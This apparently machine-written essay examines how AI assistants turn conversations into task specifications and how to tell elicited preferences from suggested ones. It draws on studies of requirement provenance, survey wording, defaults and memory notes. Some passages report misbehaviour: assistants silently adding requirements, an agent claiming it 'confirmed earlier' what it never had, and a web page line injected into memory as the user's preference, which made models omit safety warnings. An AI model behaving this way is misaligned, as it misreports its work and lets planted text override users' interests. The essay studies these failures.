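# Preferences users report and suggestions they accept: telling elicitation from manipulation in conversations with AI

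## How a conversation becomes a specification

An AI assistant is a program, built on a language model, that carries out tasks people describe in ordinary words, such as planning a trip, writing code or drafting a letter. Before it can act, it needs some account of what the person wants. The *specification* is the list of requirements, written or implicit, that the assistant will try to satisfy. A *requirement* is one item on that list that someone could check separately, such as "under 600 euros". *Elicitation* means finding out what someone wants by asking, showing examples or offering options.

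Tailors and travel agents have always helped customers turn vague wishes into specifications. A language model does this faster and offers far more suggestions, so a good part of the specification may come from the model, and the user may approve those parts with little thought or never notice them. The assistant then acts on the whole specification. The problem is telling whether the model gave the user what she already wanted or talked her into something, since the two cases can look very much alike from outside.

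### Why people leave things out

The simplest reason people leave details out of a prompt is effort. *When to Ask a Question*, by Park, Donahue and Raghavan, treats the short prompt as a reasonable trade-off. Someone who asks for a picture of a robot relaxing under a tree may have a preference about the kind of tree that is too faint to be worth typing, and lets the model guess. In the paper's mathematical version, a task has *n* open details, and the assistant asks about *k* of them, guesses the rest and gets *B* wrong. The user's utility is *n* − *k* − *B*, so one question lowers it as much as one wrong guess. With ten details, an assistant that asks three questions and then misses two details scores 5. An assistant that asks nothing and misses four scores 6, so the user is better off even though the result has more errors. The trade-off is worse for people with unusual tastes, because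 the guesses follow the majority.

People also often don't know which details matter. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected questions that three junior researchers put to a deep research agent, a program that runs many searches and writes a report with citations. When an answer disappointed them, the researchers rewrote the question until they got a good answer. In 176 of 203 pairs of original and final questions, the final question contained something that the original lacked. Of those 176 originals, 45 percent lacked a limit of scope (such as a period or population), 37 percent a technical term and 33 percent a preference about the answer. These pairs show what people find they left out once they see an answer, but they can't be used to estimate how often queries in general fall short, because they come from only three people and include only their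 failed questions.

People often leave out parts of an instruction even when they have been given all of it. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which hired annotators had to convey a full instruction through a chat window, and they conveyed all of it 34 percent of the time.

Some of the preferences people write down are mistaken. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants ranked urgency as the most important reason for wanting an AI draft, but their choices depended on how much effort the writing would take. Systems designed around the stated reasons did worse than systems that ignored them.

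An assistant that receives an incomplete instruction can guess the rest. Wen and colleagues removed details from benchmark questions and gave the incomplete versions to three research agents. One question was about using nebulized tranexamic acid to treat bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, the agent's answer focused more on coughing up blood, and its score against the original question's marking scheme fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Overall, the agents' citations supported their claims about as well as before, so a user would have seen a well-sourced report on a somewhat different question. The agents seldom asked what the user meant. GPT-5.4 with search tools asked most often, in at most 18 percent of runs, and the other two never did so in more than 5 percent.

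### Four ways to fill the gap

An assistant that does consult the user can ask an open question, such as what kind of place her parents would enjoy. This leaves the answer up to her, but the drawback is that she has to come up with it.

A closed question comes with options. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a built-in tool for asking them. The model writes one to four questions at a time, with two to four options each, and developers can add an "Other" field for free text. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) says the tool was designed this way because answering questions in plain text seemed to take users too long. *IntentRL* (2026) similarly instructs its research agent to ask one question with two or three ready answers. Users seem happy to choose from options. In *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026), a small study of people browsing for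 content, all 12 participants clicked an option in the first round instead of typing. One said of staring at a search box, "I literally don't know what to type". Four wanted to type freely later, once they had a direction.

The assistant can also show examples and let the user judge them. This suits cases where people can recognise what they like more easily than they can describe it, but the assistant then has to infer the rule behind their judgments.

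An assistant can also produce a draft for the user to correct. Kiro, a programming tool from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, expands a one-line request into written requirements. In AWS's *Introducing Kiro*, the request "Add a review system for products" becomes requirements for viewing, creating, filtering and rating reviews, each with its own acceptance criteria, and the user looks them over. Spelling out the assumptions gives the user a chance to object, but any she doesn't remove stay in the specification.

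Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026), in *How Systems Treat Intent*, reviewed 198 systems from research on human-computer interaction, mostly tools for writing, coding and design. The systems tended to show users something and ask for a reaction, even where users could have stated their wishes directly. Generating candidates now takes so little effort that showing them has displaced asking users what they want. Ram and colleagues also point out that users who are asked the same question can differ. One has an answer but hasn't said it, another doesn't care, and a third forms a preference only while replying. All three may give the same reply.

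### Generative Active Task Elicitation

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had the language model conduct the interview, a method they called Generative Active Task Elicitation (GATE). They saw a trade-off in existing methods. Users can write anything in a prompt, but they get no follow-up questions. In active learning, the system chooses each question based on earlier answers, but users can only label examples from a fixed set. GATE was an attempt to combine free text with follow-up questions.

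The formal version runs as follows. A user has judgements *f*, which assign a verdict to each case, for instance to each article she might read. An elicitation policy questions her and produces a specification *s*, here simply the transcript. A predictor *f̂*(*s*) then guesses her verdicts from the transcript. The aim is to minimise the expected value of

α · *C*(*s*) + β · *A*(*f*, *f̂*(*s*))

where *C* is the cost to the user (words typed, say), *A* is the distance between her verdicts and the predicted ones, and α and β set how much each counts. The formula takes *f* as fixed from the start. It has no place for a user whose verdicts change while the model is questioning her.

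GATE had three variants. One generated examples for the user to judge, such as an invented article on fusion cuisine. Another asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether she enjoys reading about health and wellness. The open variant asked things like what her hobbies are and why they captivate her. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in the published version of the paper, report tests with 388 people in three domains:

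- which online articles a person would want to read (16 test articles)
- when it is morally acceptable to steal a loaf of bread (28 situations)
- which strings of text look like well-formed email addresses (54 strings)

Some participants answered questions from GPT-4. For comparison, others wrote a paragraph describing their preferences or, in the article domain, labelled existing examples. Each participant used one method for up to five minutes and then judged the test cases.

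To score a method, the researchers gave GPT-4 the transcript and had it estimate the probability that the person would say yes to each test case. An estimate of 0.8 scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if the person said no, a score they called *p*(correct). They measured how far *p*(correct) rose above its level without an interview, minute by minute, and took the area under that curve. A method therefore scored higher the more it improved the predictions and the sooner it did so.

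Open questions clearly outperformed the written paragraphs for articles and email addresses and did about as well on stealing bread. Participants found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less so. The advantage was largely in speed, since after the full five minutes the differences between methods were often too small to be statistically significant. In the email domain, the written paragraphs were also a weak baseline, because they did slightly worse than no information at all. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and then accepted one ending in ".edu". Participants also overrated what they had written. On a seven-point scale, those in the article domain rated their paragraph's coverage of the important issues at 5.3 on average, but at 3.9 after seeing the test cases.

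The user gives her verdicts after the interview, so an interview that changed her preferences to match the transcript would score as well as one that discovered them. Li and colleagues checked for this by comparing, for each test question, the share of people who said yes after an interview with the share who said yes after writing a paragraph. They found no shift. That is mildly reassuring, but opposite shifts in different people cancel out in group averages. Also, the interviewer's job was to learn about tastes, and it had no plan of its own for the user to accept, whereas an assistant that proposes hotels does.

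An interviewer can steer a conversation without planning to. When the researchers tried the open model Mixtral as the interviewer, one user mentioned post-apocalyptic fiction, and Mixtral kept asking about it. More than ten turns later, the user asked to talk about running instead. Mixtral then asked whether running builds resilience, for example in post-apocalyptic emergencies.

Later work has focused largely on choosing better questions. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, had a language model list the features that might matter to a reader, then calculated which choice between two options would most reduce uncertainty about her preferences. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, deleted facts one by one from profiles of film viewers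 and trained a model to ask questions that would restore them, from the general to the specific. Tiwari (2026), in *GUIDE*, combined conversation with a calculation like Handa's to choose investment portfolios. Montazeralghaem and Tiwari both tested on simulated users, and Montazeralghaem's simulated viewers answer from a fixed profile. Because the questions can't change that profile, the test measures how well a model finds preferences but can't detect whether it creates them. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) addresses people whose vague wishes become definite when the assistant brings up options, and it acknowledges that the assistant would have more influence over what users come to want if they had no initial direction. However, its simulated users can only move towards things they were already disposed to like. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) tested on real people, who preferred the feeds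 produced through a model-led interview to the feeds they had described by hand.

### Choices as training data

Developers also use choices between two options to train the models themselves. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, they collect people's choices between alternative answers, fit a *preference model* (also called a reward model) that predicts those choices, and adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher on that model. A common formula, which Handa and colleagues also use for their interview, sets the probability that a person picks *a* over *b* to σ(score of *a* − score of *b*), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88.

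### Ana's weekend

Ana asks an assistant to plan a weekend away for her parents. She mentions straight away that she can spend 600 euros. The assistant asks what sort of place they would like, and she answers "somewhere quiet". It then offers three themes, a spa hotel, a wine region or a town with museums, and Ana picks the spa hotel. Along the way the assistant adds "four stars". Ana never comments on that. The assistant starts its search with this specification:

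- under 600 euros
- somewhere quiet
- spa hotel
- four stars

The four lines look alike on the page but have different origins. Ana brought up the money herself, and she chose the word "quiet" in reply to a question that suggested no answer. "Spa hotel" was one of three ideas the assistant offered, and she would have picked something else if it had offered three different ones. "Four stars" isn't based on anything she said.

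If no hotel meets all four requirements, the assistant has to give something up, and the list contains no reason to drop the star rating before the quiet. If it does find one and the parents enjoy themselves, Ana may give the assistant top marks, but her rating would cover the four requirements together. Her list is not unusual. In the systems that Ram and colleagues reviewed, designers rarely recorded who had contributed what, and almost never separated a tentative wish from a firm one. Which of these requirements express what Ana wanted, which did she merely go along with, and what evidence could settle it?

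## Who introduced each requirement

The *provenance* of a requirement is the record of who introduced it, and in response to what. Ana's list has no such record, but her conversation with the assistant does:

| Requirement | How it got onto the list | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| under 600 euros | Ana said it before the assistant had asked anything | volunteered |
| somewhere quiet | Ana chose the word when asked what sort of place her parents would like | answer to an open question |
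| spa hotel | the assistant proposed it and Ana agreed | accepted suggestion |
| four stars | the assistant put it in and Ana never commented | silent addition |

The budget and the quiet are *reported preferences* because Ana introduced them. The model introduces both *accepted suggestions* and *silent additions*, but the user agrees only to the former. These categories don't indicate how much Ana cares about each requirement. She may now care more about the spa than the budget, and she might have asked for four stars herself if the subject had come up.

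Requirements that a user words after seeing a model's draft are harder to attribute. Suppose the assistant shows Ana a plan with a 6:40 a.m. train, and she replies that her father can't stand early trains. The requirement came from her, since the assistant knew nothing about her father, but she probably wouldn't have mentioned it if the draft had started at ten. If the draft describes the hotel as family-run and she replies that it should definitely be family-run, she typed the requirement, but the idea came from the draft. The two cases would look the same in a record of who typed what, so the record also has to include what she had just read.

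Asking Ana a week later wouldn't help much. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people thought up short ideas for problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then wrote a sentence about each idea. They used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later, they saw the sentences again and had to say where the idea and the wording had come from. People who had done both steps alone identified the source of the idea correctly 92 percent of the time. When the chatbot had supplied the idea and they had written the sentence, they were right 38 percent of the time. Mostly they claimed the chatbot's idea as their own. The test may exaggerate the problem, because it showed people only the sentence, which they had written themselves. But a requirement that Ana words herself after reading a draft also shows her only her own wording.

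### How CoTrace works

That leaves the conversation log. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, built a program called CoTrace that goes through a log and estimates how much each side contributed to the goal. It represents a goal as a pair

*g* = (*o*, *R*)

where *o* is the desired outcome, such as a one-day itinerary for Manhattan, and *R* is a set of requirements, such as a rest stop after lunch. The analysis has four steps:

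1. A language model reads the log a few turns at a time and splits every message into small actions, such as requesting, suggesting or drafting. It labels each action as shaping the goal, executing it or neither, and lists the outcomes that the two sides are working towards.
2. For each outcome, a language model extracts the requirements and notes which actions created, revised or deleted them. Only conditions that somebody stated or adopted as binding count. Anything hedged with "ideally" or "maybe" stays out.
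3. For each requirement, the program finds earlier turns with similar wording, and the model judges whether the actions in them influenced the requirement directly, indirectly or not at all. Indirect influence scores 1 to 3 and direct influence 4 or 5. Actions in the turn where the requirement first appeared get 5.
4. The program adds up the scores.

If *I*(*a* → *r*) is the influence score of action *a* on requirement *r*, the contribution of speaker *p* in role *ρ* is

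*M*(*p*, *ρ*, *r*) = Σ *I*(*a* → *r*)

where the sum runs over all of *p*'s actions in that role. Adding these sums over all requirements gives each side's share for the whole conversation.

Ana's message stating her rule about early trains scores 5. The assistant's draft with the 6:40 train prompted that message, so the draft might score 3 as an indirect influence. CoTrace's instructions count drafting text as execution, so the 3 would go into the assistant's execution score, and its share in *shaping* this requirement would be zero. If the 3 counted toward shaping, the assistant's share would be three eighths.

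CoTrace's categories also don't quite match the four kinds above. When one party presents options and the other picks one, Kim and colleagues treat the picker as the requirement's creator and the presenter as an indirect influence, so "spa hotel" would probably count as Ana's requirement. Requirements credited to the assistant can include both suggestions the user approved and additions she never noticed. If the assistant had filtered its search by star rating without mentioning it, "four stars" wouldn't appear at all, because CoTrace only counts what somebody says in the conversation.

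### What the logs show

Kim and colleagues ran CoTrace on 638 real conversations from five chat services, covering programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Users did most of the goal shaping. The models did between 11 and 26 percent of it, depending on the task, and nearly all the execution. Given how CoTrace treats drafts, it presumably counts some of the models' influence on goals as execution.

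Models, however, introduced 33 percent of the individual requirements in academic writing, 38 percent in planning and 47 percent in data analysis. In data analysis, they overtook users as the conversations went on. Users tended to contribute broad aims, while models tended to add technical constraints, assumptions about the computing environment and checks for correctness. Users may be glad to have these suggested to them, but they are also poorly placed to notice a bad one.

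Many of the requirements that users did introduce followed something the model had said or made. One of the researchers classified 30 such cases by hand. In 18 of them, the user was reacting to material from the assistant, most often a draft or other work they wanted to refine. So the hard cases, like Ana's trains and her family-run hotel, are a normal part of these conversations.

The assistant introduced a much larger share of the requirements when the user was vague. In simulations where language models played both the user and the assistant, that share was 31 percent under ordinary conditions and 70 percent when the simulated user had instructions to be unsure and drop only hints. Some increase was inevitable because someone had to supply the details, but more than doubling is a large increase. In one session, the user mentioned only that two mathematical problems might be relevant to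 a literature review. The assistant responded with several binding requirements, including that the section be one flowing narrative without subheadings. Real users often leave out things they care about, as Wen and colleagues' rewritten questions showed, so the vague condition may be closer to everyday use than the ordinary one.

Software design also made a difference in another set of simulations, where assistants that had to write a message before using any tool contributed directly to 43 percent of requirements, against 25 percent for assistants that could act without writing one. Kim and colleagues explain that the compulsory message gives the assistant a reason to lay out plans and propose next steps. Assistants that didn't have to write a message mostly wrote to report what they had already done. These quieter assistants may have decided just as much inside their tool calls, which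 CoTrace doesn't analyze, so the lower figure doesn't show that they left more decisions to the user.

Users also get little time to object. In the simulations, assistants fully carried out 35 percent of their own requirements in the same turn they introduced them. This extra initiative did not visibly improve quality, as the number of requirements in a session had practically no correlation with the quality of the result.

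### What ten users thought of their own logs

Kim and colleagues also asked ten people to use a chatbot to plan a day out for visiting parents. The participants then reread their conversations and rated, on a five-point scale, how much each side had contributed. After looking at CoTrace's analysis of the conversation, they rated each side's contribution again.

Participants' ratings of their own part in executing the plan fell by 1.8 points on average. The questionnaire's example of execution was deciding where to go, so they were taking less credit for choices, not just for typing up an itinerary. Nine of the ten said the tool had helped them notice something new. One agreed with the final plan but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions".

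The ratings for goal shaping are less clear. Participants changed their rating of the chatbot's part by 1.6 points on average, but in both directions, so the average rating fell by only 0.4. If CoTrace was right, some of them had been giving the chatbot too much credit for the goals. The study therefore suggests that people misjudge these contributions, but not that they generally overlook the model's influence on their goals. It had ten participants, all frequent AI users, so it can't establish much more than that. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that people may have adjusted their answers to match the percentages on the screen.

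One participant objected to CoTrace's analysis, which gave her almost no credit for execution even though she had used the chatbot's output as a template and picked what she liked from it. "I guess it doesn't see the cognitive work of choosing", she wrote. She has a point, since a log can show that a user picked an option but not how carefully they considered it.

### How far to trust the scores

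A language model does the labelling, and one of the researchers checked a sample of its work from 37 conversations. About 92 percent of the requirements and 95 percent of the influence labels were correct. However, six of the nine incorrect influence labels named the wrong party, a serious error in a record of who introduced each requirement. In some of these cases, the user had stated a broad goal and the assistant had worked out the concrete requirements, but the model gave the user the main credit.

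The results also depend on which model does the labelling. GPT-5.2, which Kim and colleagues used, traced 37 percent of requirements to the assistant, while Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, traced 77 percent to the assistant in the same material. Labels from stronger models matched GPT-5.2's far better, though still not closely on which actions a requirement came from. The researchers also corrupted up to 30 percent of the labels at random, and their main results nearly always held. But random errors partly cancel out, whereas a model that consistently traced too many requirements to one party would shift every score in the same direction. This test wouldn't detect that bias.

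Even a perfect score would not show whether the influence was welcome. An assistant that reminds Ana to check for step-free access could get the same score as one that nudges her towards a pricier hotel. Kim and colleagues saw something similar when two graduate students, acting as teaching assistants, reviewed the logs of students who had used a chatbot for an assignment. The two graders broadly agreed about what one student had used it for, but one gave that student 0 points and the other gave 100. Neither changed the grade after seeing CoTrace's analysis.

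### How summaries and files lose the record

All of this assumes the full conversation is still available, but often the assistant itself no longer has it. A language model can only process a limited amount of text at once. When a long session reaches that limit, the software replaces the older part with a summary, which programmers call *compaction*.

Summaries can mix up the speakers. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) had annotators look for errors in 192 summaries of conversations between people and an assistant. Some summaries credited one speaker with the other's words, such as saying the assistant found a recipe yummy when the human had said so. Others presented what somebody said as fact, an error found in 21 percent of the summaries. In Ana's case, such an error could turn "the assistant suggested a spa hotel" into "the parents want a spa hotel". The summaries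 came from Llama 3.3, now an old model, so the rate may not hold for current ones.

Newer models still lose track of sources. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, studied a programming agent that had found a way to do what its user wanted just before compaction. They replayed that moment 35 times with an ordinary summary. The summaries turned the agent's open investigation into a finding that the user's request was impossible, and in the clearest cases the agent then treated this as its own discovery. In one run it wrote "I confirmed earlier" about something it had never confirmed. Most of the agents knew they were working from a summary but still didn't keep track of where each claim had come from. This was a single case with a fairly small model, and the lost record concerned the agent's own conclusions, but summaries also rewrite the user's wishes in the same voice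 as everything else.

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found that in real programming sessions, compaction summaries dropped instructions on how to work or what to avoid about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. The agent can recover much of what it has forgotten by rereading its own files, but the user's instructions often exist only in the conversation. This suggests that compaction may lose a user's instruction such as "don't touch the login page", while a requirement the agent silently added survives because it is already built into the code.

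Summaries sometimes contain rules that nobody made. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examined the notes agents write when handing work to a successor. About 7 percent of one small model's summaries and 4 percent of another's contained restrictions that the conversation didn't support. Of 18 such summaries examined more closely, 14 extended a real restriction too far. Well under 1 percent of summaries contained invented permissions.

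Specification files, such as the ones Kiro writes, have a similar problem, since programming agents fill the gaps with their own assumptions. A practitioner interviewed for *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) described the agent as "making a decision even if I don't". Another interviewee's team writes "must" instead of "should", because the agent may treat "should" as optional. That makes sense for getting instructions followed, but a passing thought and a firm demand can then end up with the same wording. Outsiders can't easily tell who wrote what either. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) classified public specification files using a prompt that describes the document as written by a developer, or by an AI agent on the developer's behalf, without specifying which.

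### "User prefers spa hotels"

Many assistants also have a *long-term memory*, a set of notes about the user that they consult in later conversations. After Ana's weekend, a note might read "user prefers spa hotels", with no record that the assistant proposed the spa or that the trip was for her parents.

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed 2,050 memories from the ChatGPT accounts of people who had donated their data. For 96 percent of the memories, they found no user request to remember anything. A language model compared each memory with what the user had written and classified 77 percent as stated or paraphrased, 14 percent as reasonable inferences and 9 percent as having weak or no support. One user had typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", which is probably true but isn't something the user had said. Another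 had asked for a more interesting occupation for someone in a piece of work. ChatGPT saved that the person was now a creative director for a sustainable fashion brand, a detail that wasn't in the request and presumably came from ChatGPT's own answer.

Dash and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's memories are mostly faithful, and report that 84 percent are grounded in the user's context. This figure is based on word overlap, and the text they compared included earlier memories that ChatGPT had written. With only the user's messages from the same conversation, the figure was 63 percent. More importantly, overlap with the user's words can't show who had the idea. If Ana types "the spa hotel, please", a note about spa hotels matches her message well, whoever first suggested the hotel.

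A wrong note can do real damage later. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested five models on 100 everyday decisions and changed only what the assistant remembered about the user. The notes came about in several ways:

- A user mentioned in an unrelated chat that they got anxious and were hopeless with numbers and forms. Three models saved this every time and the other two usually did, often as a general trait.
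- A user asked for a two-line summary of a news article. One model, GLM-5.3 Flash, turned this into a lasting preference for short answers in 45 percent of cases.
- A user asked for a summary of a web page that contained a line addressed to AI assistants. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always saved the content of that line as the user's own preference for short answers without warnings.

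After saving the planted preference, those two models left out something critical in 93 and 84 percent of later answers, compared with 21 and 7 percent when the page had no such line. When a user with an attached garage asked where to put a generator out of the rain, Gemini answered "Under an eave or awning" and didn't mention carbon monoxide. On questions that depend on personal values, such as which kind of life insurance to buy, the two models simply picked an option in 80 and 95 percent of answers, but almost never did so with a neutral memory. The mistake is avoidable, since the planted line barely affected GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5.

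Part of the problem is how notes about users are stored. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, observe that memory systems usually store claims "without their evidential basis", so a taste that a user has shown many times looks the same as one inferred from a single purchase. They add that a gift for a friend reveals little about the buyer's own taste, which is the problem in the example of Ana's spa. Their system stores each note with its evidence, the situations it applies to and whether it still holds. *Reglos* (2026) describes a memory that links every fact to its source messages and marks whether it is the user's belief, an objective fact or something the assistant said. Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, likewise want stored goals to show who authored them and to separate the goals a person has endorsed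 from those a system has inferred.

Evidence for a preference needs to include who made the proposal. The extraction prompt in *MemBubble* (2026) rejects any note that lacks a verbatim quote from the user, but a note quoting "the spa hotel, please" would pass regardless of who proposed the hotel. Suppose the assistant then uses that note to offer Ana a spa hotel first on her next three trips, and she says yes each time. In her record, she has now chosen a spa hotel on four separate occasions, so the preference looks like one of her best supported.

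## What a yes to a suggestion shows

If Ana accepts an assistant's suggestion of a spa hotel on four trips, her record shows four acceptances. How strongly they show that she prefers spa hotels depends on how often people with no particular wish for one accept the same suggestion, and her record doesn't include that rate.

### A pool at the hotel

The numbers in this example are invented. An assistant plans trips for 1,000 people, and 200 of them want a hotel with a pool. It offers everyone a pool. Of the 200 who want one, 95 percent accept, which makes 190 people. Of the other 800, 60 percent accept too, because a pool sounds nice and they have no reason to refuse. That makes another 480. So 670 people have said yes, and only 190 of them wanted a pool. By Bayes' rule,

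P(wants | yes) = (0.95 × 0.2) / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 0.28

The yes raises the chance that a user wanted a pool by only eight points, from 20 percent before the offer to 28 percent.

Now suppose the assistant instead asks an open question about what matters to them in a hotel. Thirty percent of those who want a pool mention one (60 people), and so do 1 percent of the rest (8 people). Someone who brings up a pool unprompted therefore has about an 88 percent chance (60/68) of wanting one. But 140 people who want a pool don't mention it.

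| What the user does | Share of those who want a pool | Share of the rest | Chance that this user wants a pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| accepts the offer | 95% | 60% | 28% |
| declines the offer | 5% | 40% | 3% |
| mentions a pool unprompted | 30% | 1% | 88% |
| answers without mentioning a pool | 70% | 99% | 15% |

The ratio between the two middle columns gives the strength of the evidence. An acceptance multiplies the odds that someone wanted a pool by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, while an unprompted mention multiplies them by 30. A refusal cuts the odds to an eighth. An assistant that relies on offers will therefore put pools into hundreds of specifications whose owners never wanted one, but relying on open questions will miss 70 percent of the people who did.

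Asking users what they want before offering a suggestion doesn't solve this. If the two replies are unrelated except through whether the user wants a pool, a user who doesn't mention one and then accepts it has about a 22 percent chance of wanting it, which is close to the assistant's estimate before it asked.

Repeated acceptances may not help either. With these numbers, four independent yeses would raise the chance that the user wants a pool to 61 percent. But if the same people say yes every time, whether because they want a pool or because they are easygoing, four yeses are no stronger evidence than one, and the chance stays at 28 percent. Ana's four spa hotels could also be no stronger evidence than one, particularly if the assistant lists the spa first each time.

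The result depends most on the 60 percent figure. If only 10 percent of the people who don't want a pool accepted one, a yes would raise the chance that someone wants a pool to 70 percent. The example also assumes that people know what they want before anyone asks, but a question can itself form a preference. Survey researchers have dealt with these problems for decades, and some of their experiments show roughly how large the effects can be.

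### Open and closed questions

In an experiment published in 1979, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked comparable groups of people what they would most prefer in a job. One group answered in their own words. The other chose from a card with five options: high income, no danger of being fired, short hours, chances for advancement, and important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reports that 59.1 percent of those who saw the card chose accomplishment, but only 21.3 percent of the open answers fell into the nearest matching category, "stimulating work". Advancement accounted for 17.2 percent of answers with the card and 1.8 percent without it. The shares for income and job security were about the same in both versions, perhaps because people think of them without help.

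Nearly 60 percent of the open answers didn't fit any of the five options. Many people said they wanted pleasant work, good conditions or a job they liked, but almost everyone who saw the card picked something from it. Schuman and Presser then rewrote the options to match what people had volunteered, but the new list still covered only 58 percent of open answers.

It's hard to say which version came closer to what people wanted. The card may have reminded them of something they valued, or it may have supplied an answer that sounded good. Kalton and Schuman point out that researchers can check answers about wages against payroll records but have no such records for opinions. Experiments like this can therefore show that wording matters, but not which wording is best. Schuman and Presser found indirect evidence that answers to well-made closed questions are sometimes the more valid ones.

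The US polling organisation Pew Research Center found a similar difference after the 2008 presidential election, when it asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. Pew's *Writing Survey Questions* reports that 58 percent chose the economy when it was one of five options, while 35 percent named it in answer to an open question. Only 8 percent of those given the five options named something else, though they were free to, compared with 43 percent of those asked the open question.

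Claude Code's questions include an optional "Other" field. If users behave like Pew's voters, most of those who would have given an answer that isn't listed will pick from the list anyway, so an assistant can't conclude from few "Other" answers that its options covered what people wanted.

Some surveys let people add their own answers to the list of choices. *Wiki surveys* describes one that Salganik and Karen Levy ran with the New York City Mayor's Office on how to make the city greener. It began with 25 ideas from the office. Residents chose the better of two ideas at a time and could submit their own for others to judge. About 1,400 people took part and submitted 464 new ideas. Eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas came from residents. A fixed list of 25 would have missed all eight, although with so many new ideas, some were bound to end up near the top.

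An open question is as informative as the pool example assumes only if people rarely mention things they don't care about. There is fairly good evidence for this. An experiment in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* (Geer 1991) found that open answers do on balance reflect people's important concerns. *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?* (Geer 1988) found that almost everyone answered open questions, and that the few who didn't seemed uninterested in the particular question rather than unable to answer such questions in general. This counts against an older worry that open questions mainly test how well people express themselves. Open questions do go unanswered more often than closed ones, partly because picking an option takes less time and effort (Pew Research Center, *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates*).

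Question order matters too. Pew finds that people who answer closed questions first are much more likely to mention things those questions raised when they later answer an open one. If the assistant shows Ana a spa, a wine region and a museum town, and then asks whether anything else would make the weekend special, her answer "a massage, maybe" is weaker evidence than it would have been at the start.

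### Agreeing with opposite statements

People also tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, which survey researchers call *acquiescence*. Schuman and Presser gave one group the statement that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness in the United States, and gave another group the opposite statement, that social conditions are more to blame. If people had answered only according to their views, the share agreeing with the first statement would have equalled the share disagreeing with the second. Instead, 59.6 percent agreed with the first and only 43.2 percent disagreed with the second. Leaving aside anyone without an opinion, this means that at least 16 percent of people would have agreed with whichever statement they were given.

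Pew reports that less educated and less informed people agree more readily, and that this tendency is stronger with an interviewer than on a form filled in alone. It recommends asking people to choose between two statements instead of asking whether they agree with one. A chatbot uses writing, like a form, but behaves somewhat like an interviewer, so it isn't obvious which setting it resembles more. An assistant can likewise ask Ana whether she would prefer a spa hotel or a simple guesthouse, instead of asking whether she would like a spa hotel.

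People will also give opinions on things they know nothing about. Kalton and Schuman describe two questions about proposed laws that few respondents, if any, could have heard of. Thirty percent gave an opinion anyway, but this fell to 10 percent or less when the questions included a "no opinion" option. An assistant could also add "I don't mind" to its list of hotel themes, so that indifferent users can more easily say so.

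### Defaults

"Four stars" got into Ana's specification without anyone asking her about it. The closest parallel in research on choice is a *default*, an option that takes effect unless the person changes it. In the standard experiment, one group has to tick a box to get something (opt-in) and another has to tick a box to avoid it (opt-out).

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 such comparisons with 73,675 participants in all. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations. In the 38 comparisons where people simply took the option or didn't, this came to 27 percentage points. To see what that means for a requirement nobody objected to, suppose that 30 percent of people would tick a box themselves and 57 percent would leave it ticked. Then only about half of those who leave it ticked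 would have chosen the option on their own. (The 30 percent is invented, and some of the people who didn't tick may have wanted the option and not bothered.)

The effects varied widely around the average. Defaults had a clear positive effect in 46 of the comparisons, no clear effect in ten and a negative effect in two. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked whether researchers had left disappointing results unpublished. They found that, if anything, large effects were missing, but they warn that such tests are unreliable when results vary this much. White (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, notes that recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects, including policy studies in which a default donation didn't increase giving. No single figure for defaults can therefore replace the missing figure in Ana's case.

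Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had larger effects when people took them as a recommendation or as the existing state of affairs, and that they worked better in consumer decisions than in environmental ones. Booking a hotel through an assistant is a consumer decision, and people may well read the assistant's proposals as expert advice. Accepting advice can be sensible. But if Ana leaves the four stars in place because she thinks the assistant knows hotels, her silence is evidence that she trusts it and little evidence of whether she cares about stars. If she never saw the line, her silence isn't evidence of anything.

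### Permission prompts

Claude Code, a programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of these prompts but reject 39 percent of plans, which outline what the agent intends to do.

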